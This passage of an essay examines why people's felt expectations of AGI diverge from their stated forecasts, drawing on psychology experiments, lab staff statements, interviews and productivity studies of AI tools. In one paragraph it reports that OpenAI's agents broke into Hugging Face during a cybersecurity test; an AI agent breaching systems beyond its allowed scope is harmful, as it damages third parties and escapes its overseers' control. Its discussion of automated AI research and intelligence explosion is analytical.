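The experiment can help to explain calm about AGI only if lived experience outweighs what people have read. A forecast is a description, and the students who had only a description gave rare outcomes *too much* weight. By that standard, someone who reads that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2032 should give that chance more weight than it deserves. Their experience, however, is of many years in which computers got better and people still went to work. The experimenters also counted an outcome as rare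 if its probability was 20% or less, and the engineer's forecast is 69%. But years in which a technology transforms most kinds of work are rare, and her everyday expectations presumably come from the years she has lived through.

Psychologists have also disagreed about what the button experiment showed. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, checked each choice in the original data against the outcomes that the student had seen. On that basis, most of the choices fitted the standard theory, in which people give rare outcomes too much weight. They then ran a version in which 46 students also estimated the probabilities, and the estimates closely matched the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97. In their view, the original students seemed to neglect rare outcomes mainly because they had never seen them. Barron and Ursino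 (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error doesn't fully explain the result. The difference between reading the odds and trying the options does seem to be real, though usually smaller than in 2004. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later put it at 18.7 points when one option is safe and 7 points when both are risky.

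Fox and Hadar's explanation is the more useful one for AGI. If they are right, a person who doesn't expect AGI may be summarising her experience accurately, since it contains no AGI. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to treat that experience as a large enough sample to settle the matter. If some kind of upheaval has a 2% chance of happening each year, about 45% of people would live through forty years without seeing it, so forty years without one are weak evidence that it can't happen. The buttons also had fixed odds, whereas the chance of AGI arriving in a given year surely depends on how good AI already is. The fact that AGI didn't arrive in 1995 is therefore hardly evidence about 2028.

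False alarms can also teach people to stay calm. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff discuss South Koreans, who go about their business within range of North Korea's missiles. Between 1984 and March 2020, the North carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests, and no war followed. Yet South Koreans reacted quickly to COVID-19 while most other countries delayed, perhaps because they had come close to an epidemic of another virus, MERS, in 2015. People who have heard for decades that thinking machines are imminent have also lived through many false alarms, but nobody has had an experience with AGI comparable to South Korea's with MERS. The false alarms are a decent reason to doubt a new forecast only if it rests on the same grounds as the old ones.

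### Feelings follow pictures more than odds

The evidence so far concerns choices, but a felt expectation also involves emotion. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) reviewed a large body of research and concluded that people assess a risk and have feelings about it at the same time. Their assessment depends mostly on how likely and how bad the outcome is, while their feelings depend heavily on how vividly they can picture it and how soon it is due, and surprisingly little on its probability.

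In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, roughly in line with the odds. To avoid a brief, painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%. A similar though weaker pattern appeared with pleasant outcomes, such as a coupon towards a trip to Paris and Rome. Other researchers measured heart rate and sweating while people waited for a possible shock. Reactions grew with the strength of the shock, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero.

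This would explain why the engineer can move from 40% to 69% without feeling anything new, and why one person can be terrified by a 5% chance of AGI while another talks cheerfully about a 70% chance. Neither person should use the strength of her feelings to judge how likely AGI is.

If emotion depends so much on mental pictures, AGI is hard to feel strongly about. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", although the second policy also covers terrorism. People can picture a hijacking, and Carlsmith could picture nano-bots, but nobody has seen the kind of AI that most forecasts of AGI are about. Any picture detailed enough to stir emotion is probably wrong in most of its details, so a sensible person has some reason to distrust it. The review also suggests that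 evolution has prepared people to fear some things and not others. Many recoil from a caged spider but feel nothing about cars or cigarettes, even when they know the risks. A computer program seems more like a cigarette than a spider in this respect, though this is only an analogy.

Whether the missing emotion does any harm is a separate question. The man in Ilya Sutskever's anecdote, who lost his emotions and then struggled to choose his socks, resembles patients studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In a card game that Damasio and his colleagues devised, two of the four decks paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win. Like healthy players, they avoided a $100 deck just after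 a loss, but they returned to it sooner and often went bankrupt. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the $100 decks, but the patients did not.

The game looks like an extreme case of accepting something without expecting it, and it is the best evidence here that calm can lead to losses. But Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients lost because the experimenters had designed the exciting decks to lose. If those decks had paid more in the long run, the fearless players would have done better. The brain damage may also have impaired their planning in other ways. And the healthy players had learned to sweat by repeatedly losing money on the same decks, while nobody can have that kind of repeated experience with AGI.

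### Twelve minutes, one week, six years

Nearness in time affects feelings too. Psychologists treat it as one part of *psychological distance*, which also includes distance in space and from one's own social circle. In a 1971 experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Breznitz told people that they would receive a strong shock in three, six or twelve minutes. The twelve-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. In a later study, Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds.

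On this account, the engineer could give the same 69% in 2031 as she does today and be far more agitated about it. Her calm today would reflect how far off the event is, rather than a mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues think the pattern makes biological sense, because an animal that feared distant and immediate dangers equally would not survive for long. But the experiment had only nine volunteers, and twelve minutes is far shorter than six years. The people waiting for a shock also knew exactly when it was due, while people expecting AGI may not know when it is a week away.

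A reply to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a reason to doubt that nearness is enough by itself. The writer was living in New York in early 2020, when the city had officially recorded a handful of COVID-19 cases. A friend had argued, as the writer remembers it, that hundreds of thousands of people were going to die. The writer understood from Italy's outbreak that, if America followed the same course, a few cases would become hundreds in less than a month. The writer and others emailed their university, urging it to move classes online. The writer also recalls, less certainly, phoning home to ask their parents to be careful at some large events. Otherwise little changed, and the writer "wasn't really feeling it in my gut". The writer was shocked when the university did close its classrooms.

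The danger was weeks away and in the writer's own city, and both the trend and the pictures were available from Italy. If that didn't produce a felt expectation, moving the date of AGI forward from 2032 to 2028 may not do much either. Unlike many South Koreans, the writer had no memory of an epidemic disrupting their own life. The emails still went out before the shock, so people can act sensibly on a forecast they don't feel.

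The comparison makes the AGI forecast look better supported than it is. Epidemics had happened before, this one was already happening in Italy, and a few weeks of the same growth would bring it to New York. Forecasting AGI means extending a trend to a kind of system that nobody has yet seen, so someone who stays calm about it is more likely to be right than someone who stayed calm about the epidemic. There is also a selection effect, because people tell stories like this about forecasts that came true. Someone who accepted an alarming forecast, felt nothing and then saw it turn out wrong would have no shock to remember, and probably wouldn't write to a forum about it.

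## Do people inside the labs feel it?

Some lab employees say they do, though in several cases the feeling came only after a particular result or incident, and nobody has measured how common it is. One would expect the gap between abstract and felt belief to be smallest inside the labs. If people fail to expect AGI because they have never lived through anything like it and can't picture it, then the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic have an advantage, because they use the strongest models first and those models are changing their jobs.

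### A night at the office

The most detailed account is by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow gave him the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He and a colleague spent that night at the office "trying to process the sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime, not thinking about products or benchmark scores.

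Unlike the woman whose office was closing, Pachocki had new information. Until he saw those results he couldn't be confident that the method would scale, so that night he was partly just updating his forecast. But he also describes having to work to absorb a conclusion he had already drawn, at a company whose staff had chanted "Feel the AGI" at a party about six months earlier. That conclusion was also mild by the slogan's standards, since "in our lifetime" could mean several decades away.

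He wrote this three years later, in an essay urging AI companies not to race, and opening with a sleepless night helps make that case. The account is decent evidence that one senior researcher, and perhaps his colleague, went through the change, but it is no evidence about their coworkers.

Sam Altman has described something similar in less detail. In February 2026 he told an interviewer that takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would be faster than he had originally thought, and that this was "stressful and anxiety-inducing". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he attributed the change in his forecast to the technology OpenAI was already using to speed up its own research. His emotions had changed along with his forecast, as they should if they are a response to it. But a chief executive might also say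 this to interest investors, because calling a product alarming implies that it is powerful.

That July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was comparing it with other breaches, so the remark doesn't mean that AGI had felt unreal to him before.

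In September 2026, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that employees, himself included, were starting to feel the scale of the capabilities very strongly, and that there were many ways for things to go very badly, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which quotes him in translation. Another OpenAI researcher, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. OpenAI had been trying to build AGI for more than ten years, so if "starting" is the right translation, many of its staff had presumably worked on it without feeling it. But both men were reacting to what AI could already do, so they may have been describing shock at a model's abilities more than an expectation about the future.

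People at Anthropic have made similar statements. Jack Clark, a co-founder, spoke in May 2026 of a "vertiginous sense of progress", as quoted in AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He was writing about danger rather than capability, but "really" and "earnestly" suggest that he expected readers to doubt his sincerity. Some readers do doubt it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which carried his post, also quoted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, on the long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

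### Twenty-five interviews

Public statements come from the few people who choose to make them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) instead draws on interviews about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part, and each was interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

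Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements, while the academics' answers ranged widely and several expected major obstacles. All the lab researchers said they discussed the matter regularly at work, and one praised the company's leaders for raising it themselves. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about it, and another said that anyone who brought it up in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

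Regular discussion is a sign of salience, which is half of what "feeling the AGI" means here, but talk can be idle. One lab researcher said that even colleagues who are "not believers in AGI or something" join these conversations. The interviewers asked whether people's colleagues were worried or excited, and in follow-ups whether they treated the subject as a thought experiment or as a matter for serious planning. Those questions are well suited to measuring the gap between felt and abstract belief, but the paper's four charts only show answers to other questions.

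One lab researcher could say when they expected AI to reach a certain level of capability, but couldn't picture what might follow. Asked about an intelligence explosion, they compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing is visible, and said they couldn't see what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. They also followed a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. By their reading, that length was doubling about every four months and would reach 40 hours after five more doublings. That would be twenty months after the interview, in spring 2027. "You can put it on a calendar," they said, and they assumed the trend would hold when making their own plans.

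The study has weaknesses. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through referrals or contacts in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and people who found the topic silly had little reason to accept the invitation. Claude, itself a frontier company's product, did much of the sorting of answers into categories. The seven current lab employees were interviewed before the events of 2026, and their answers can illustrate a range of attitudes but can't show how common each one is.

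Companies have surveyed more of their staff, but on narrower questions. In an earlier survey, Anthropic asked its engineers and researchers how they used Claude. They reported using it in 60% of their work, most often to fix errors in code and find their way around the company's software, and they said it made them 50% more productive. Someone could give those answers whether they expected AGI next year or never. Staff surveys are hard to interpret even on such practical matters, and a question about whether staff "feel" AGI would be harder to word. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that a different survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing, and pointed to earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers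 to such questions.

### What insiders see first

The most obvious advantage of working at a lab is access to models that nobody else can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The lead isn't always that large. In the summer of 2026, insiders had a better tool than the public did, though probably not a vastly better one. That August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but a smaller step than the one Anthropic's staff had seen earlier in the year.

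Insiders can also run their models for much longer. Michael Parekh, in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026), compared a subscriber's allowance with one research run at Anthropic, which produced about 31 million tokens (the word fragments used to meter AI use) in some 36 hours. He used an outside estimate that a $200-a-month plan allows about $2,500 of use a month at list prices. At $40 per million tokens, that is roughly 60 million tokens a month, or about 3 million in 36 hours, a tenth of the research run's total. He estimates that a typical subscriber uses a fifth of that allowance.

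The comparison slightly overstates the labs' advantage. By Parekh's figures, 31 million tokens from the best public model would cost about $1,250. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but any sizeable company could pay for the same day and a half of computing. It couldn't buy access to the unreleased model, though, and few outsiders have a reason to run a model on one hard problem for that long and read the output.

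Researchers also see AI used heavily in their daily work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects the companies' own figures. As of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour, up from 3.1 in early September (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*), a rise of more than 80% in under three months. This ratio counts effort and doesn't measure how much of the work was useful or how much faster the research went.

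Lab staff are like participants in the button experiment who have pressed the button more often than anyone else and whose most recent presses have all paid out. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the main difference was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The researcher said that people in the labs remember what the models were like two years ago and what objections critics were raising then, and have watched those objections turn out to be false.

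Lab employees have also seen the failures, which outsiders seldom hear about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and that researchers still handed over very little high-level planning. Employees' rich experience covers coding, mathematics and AI research, but they have about as much direct experience as everyone else for judging how soon AI could run a hospital or a building site.

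### Evidence or company?

A lab employee also works among people who share the expectation, so it is hard to tell how much of her belief comes from the models and how much from her colleagues. Suppose she starts at even odds on AGI by 2032, then watches a demonstration succeed. If success is twice as likely when AGI is coming by that date as when it isn't, her odds should rise to two to one, or 67%. Five colleagues who saw the same demonstration then tell her that it convinced them. If she counts each colleague's opinion as new evidence of equal strength, she doubles her odds five more times and reaches 64 to one, or 98%, even though all the evidence comes from one demonstration. Her colleagues' views deserve some weight when they have seen things she hasn't, as must often happen in a large company.

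Hiring makes lab staff more alike in their beliefs before they see any internal results. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. To illustrate with made-up but plausible numbers, if 30% of AI researchers had short timelines and were four times as likely as the rest to apply to a lab, they would make up 63% of applicants. The effect of departures is less clear. Doubters presumably tend to leave a company whose purpose they find fanciful, but some of the people who resigned in 2026 took the prospect of advanced AI more seriously than they thought their employers did.

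A good study would ask new employees for a forecast on their first day and again six months later, and would compare those who have access to unreleased models with those who don't. Without one, we have only a few scattered comparisons. The four former lab employees among the interviewees had mixed views on how clear the path was. People who leave should keep what the evidence taught them and lose whatever they absorbed from the company, so these mixed views hint at social influence inside the labs. But four people are a small sample, and their doubts may be why they left. One professor who doesn't work at a lab saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one lab researcher thought change would be much more gradual than talk of an explosion implies. Inside access therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong belief in imminent advanced AI.

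A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and that people in China tend to think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. Engineers at those companies also watch their models improve month after month. If the professor is right about their attitudes, watching models improve isn't enough to make an employee feel that advanced AI is imminent, and they also need colleagues who treat the improvement as leading there. But this is one person's impression of a large industry, and Chinese engineers may have had less progress to watch.

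The timing of changes in mood is more informative. Andrew Curran, a commentator with acquaintances at the labs, wrote that their attitudes began to shift in June 2026. He attributed this to models that kept working on a task for longer and to growing capabilities in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that he was relying on personal experience. An unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in in July had started a broader shift in thinking about how to scale AI safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). If Curran has the month right, some insiders were responding to what they saw in tests before there was any public alarm that could have influenced them.

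By September, some staff were growing more anxious because other staff had spoken up. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, describe employees' public warnings as "fueling anxiety inside these companies". Hiring and agreement among colleagues can explain why expectations at a lab are generally high, but the new models and the break-in are likelier explanations for why moods changed that summer.

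### Who has been asked

Nearly all this evidence concerns researchers and chief executives. All eleven current and former lab employees whom Field and colleagues interviewed were research scientists, so the study can't show whether product or policy staff feel AGI less. Product staff might, since they spend their days hearing what the model got wrong for customers and have quarterly targets to meet. One interviewee, a startup founder, said superintelligence is the main concern for many researchers, while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

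At least one non-engineer on the policy side can also vividly picture what is coming. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a personal essay about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble companies or even societies. He may be unusual in his department. Several lab employees complained to Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. This suggests a difference by rank as well, though an executive could feel strongly that AGI is coming and still be too relaxed about its risks.

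"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026, has been signed by more lab staff than any other. It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories from leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many of them no doubt feel strongly, but signing takes a minute, and people can support a precaution without feeling worried. The total also doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the statement and decided against signing.

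### Getting used to it

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring technical problems to a colleague. By September 2026 they had stopped, because agents were handling most of the problems. This would have astonished an AI researcher in 2022, but the company mentioned it in a blog post as one of several signs of progress. A lab researcher arguing against fixed limits on AI capabilities had earlier told Field and colleagues that AI research might one day be automated, "and then it's just like not that big of a deal".

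Outsiders also get used to advances in AI. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued that there was no longer much point in asking how good a model is. It compared this to judging a chess program by whether it can beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, which even a free app on an old phone can do.

The chess comparison shows that emotion can fade while expectation remains. People are no longer amazed when a phone beats a grandmaster, but they expect it to win without thinking about it. If lab staff get used to AI in that way, they will stop feeling the AGI in the sense used here but will plan for it as sensibly as ever. The worse possibility is that each advance comes to seem ordinary as soon as it arrives, so that AGI always seems as far away as before.

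Pachocki's essay contains an example of the first kind. He writes that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after several projects had improved steadily as they used more of it. The company then went looking for far more computing power than it had planned to buy. That expectation governed its plans, and after a while presumably nobody got excited about it. Yet six years later Pachocki needed a night at the office to take in where the trend was leading, which suggests that someone can be used to steady progress without expecting its result.

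Researchers at the labs could evidently still be surprised in November 2026. The recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic "have shocked researchers", Mills reported, although the leaders of both companies had been forecasting superhuman AI for years. She mentions several achievements of unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician presented the proof with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. According to Parekh, mathematicians are still debating exactly what the proof achieved. As with the engineer and her month-long project, the shock is a sign of a gap between felt and abstract belief only in people who had forecast something of the kind.

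## Is the feeling a reliable guide to what AI can do?

Both having the feeling and lacking it are poor guides to what AI can do, on the evidence so far. Nobody can check today whether a feeling about 2032 is right. But people also have impressions of what AI is doing for them now, and researchers have compared some of these with measurements.

### Feeling faster

The cleanest comparison is a randomised trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without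 AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job, with even odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tools, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each of the 246 jobs.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a job took by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts who read a detailed description of the trial were further off. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 38%.

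The programmers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. This shift may have misled them, since some said the work took less effort, and perhaps they assumed it was also faster.

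The trial was small, with sixteen programmers, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their code well, so AI could help them less than it would have helped a newcomer. More than half had never used Cursor, although those who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the trial may have missed the jobs where AI helped most. But the programmers' estimate of a 20% speedup was for the jobs in the trial, so the missing jobs can't explain why it was so far from the measured result.

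METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the keenest users of AI were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

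So the second study is only weak evidence about the size of the gain, and METR is changing the design. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a 20% speed-up after adjusting for the missing people and jobs, using assumptions that its author chose because they favour high figures.

Within about a year, the best answer to whether AI speeds up experienced programmers went from "probably not" to "probably". The first trial's finding about impressions still stands. Programmers said AI made them faster when it was slowing them down, and they say the same now that it probably does make them faster, so their reports are weak evidence of its effect.

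People can also judge AI's effect on their own work correctly but misjudge its effect on their team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per developer and the number of incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer who finishes early and passes the code on for review may not notice these increases.

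### Twelve times or twice?

Staff at the labs report much larger effects than the programmers in METR's trials. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave it internal data and access to staff. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

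METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the models' scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

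Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Twelve and two could both be honest figures. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments and arguing about the results, which AI doesn't speed up. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 of a week, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast overall. A researcher who answers "12" is applying the speedup in coding to the whole job. Anthropic has been more careful about a similar figure. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

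The staff did get the direction right, while Anthropic's formal account erred on the low side. Anyone who dismissed the staff's enthusiasm and trusted the official document would also have been misled. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

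The figure of two is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but thought the size of the speed-up was hard to estimate precisely.

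People outside the labs find such questions just as hard. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026. Its *Featured Research* reports a median answer of a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size. METR (2026) still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't.

In an internal survey, Anthropic also asked researchers whether Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. One of 18 thought it could, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* To answer, respondents have to picture everything a new colleague does in a month, including the dull parts, whereas people asked "how much faster are you?" may think of their most productive afternoon. That is a reason to trust answers to the replacement question somewhat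 more, but the sample is tiny. Even if the 18 were chosen at random, one yes would be consistent with a true share of researchers anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

### What the testers of GPT-4.5 noticed

Sam Altman's post about GPT-4.5 can be compared with how the model turned out. On 17 February 2025, he wrote that trying it had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he expected. Four weeks earlier, according to BGR, he had told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

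OpenAI released the model ten days after his post. That day, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the model's capabilities already lagged behind competitors'. In three sets of comparisons published by OpenAI, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to the older GPT-4o between 57% and 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reported that developers had to pay $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.5 would be its last model that didn't reason step by step before answering, and Axios suggested that it might mark the end of an era.

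The testers had noticed real strengths in GPT-4.5. In *On GPT-4.5*, thezvi praised the model's taste, writing and feel for context, but recommended other models for reasoning and code. People are used to judging a mind by its conversation, so a model that talks well can seem closer to AGI than one that is better at those tasks. Reasoning models accounted for most of the faster progress that followed.

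During his night at the office in 2023, Jakub Pachocki was reacting to early research results, whereas the testers were reacting to the experience of using a finished product. His feeling turned out to be the better guide to where the technology was going, probably because he was responding to a result about future models. One success and one disappointment can't establish a rule, and nobody has counted how often researchers lost sleep over results that came to nothing.

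### Unimpressed and wrong

People who expected little change have also made mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its regular AI surveys was substantially underestimating progress.

METR's findings at Anthropic surprised people who study AI for a living. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report changed the minds of experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. If METR is right about the pace, all of these people had thought carefully about the subject and still estimated too low.

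An accurate impression of AI's abilities can quickly go out of date, as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show. In this benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at the launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%, and on 24 July its successor Opus 5 scored 30.2% and solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved, as The Decoder reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% on a set-up that used features OpenAI designed to help the model manage long stretches of information.

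Someone who watched the models struggle in March was right to think that AI couldn't do the task, but would have been wrong to expect the same in September. The programmers in METR's first trial instead misjudged how AI was affecting their work at the time. One person can easily make both errors, overrating this year's tools and underrating next year's.

The benchmark result does not show that people who feel the AGI were right. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% depends on the software around the model. Still, someone who vividly expected rapid progress would have been less surprised by the summer of 2026 than someone who expected it to be like the spring.

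### "A dream, unmoored from reality"

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Heaven denies that the feeling is even an attempt to respond to evidence. Heaven (2025) argues that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology. It's a dream, unmoored from reality." Heaven had reported on AI for more than ten years and had watched the idea move from the fringe to the centre of the industry. In an excerpt reposted as *Are you feeling it?*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor grants that people have always heard that some new thing is the future, but says that computers and the internet existed, while AGI doesn't. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes another of Heaven's interviewees, the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, who sees magical thinking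 in the popular idea of AGI and connects it with the religious imagery of conspiracy theories.

Other critics supply parts of the same case. The writer Adam Becker, whose argument Lawfare summarises, holds that long before ChatGPT, a few people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, created a loosely shared vision of what AI would do. Tech Policy Press argues that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Together, these points make a serious argument. The expectation came before the evidence, companies profit from it, the vague definition of AGI makes it hard to disprove, and each believer can cite the confidence of the others. None of this requires anyone to be lying or stupid. But if a community like this would feel that AGI was near whether or not it was, an outsider can learn nothing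 about AGI from the feeling.

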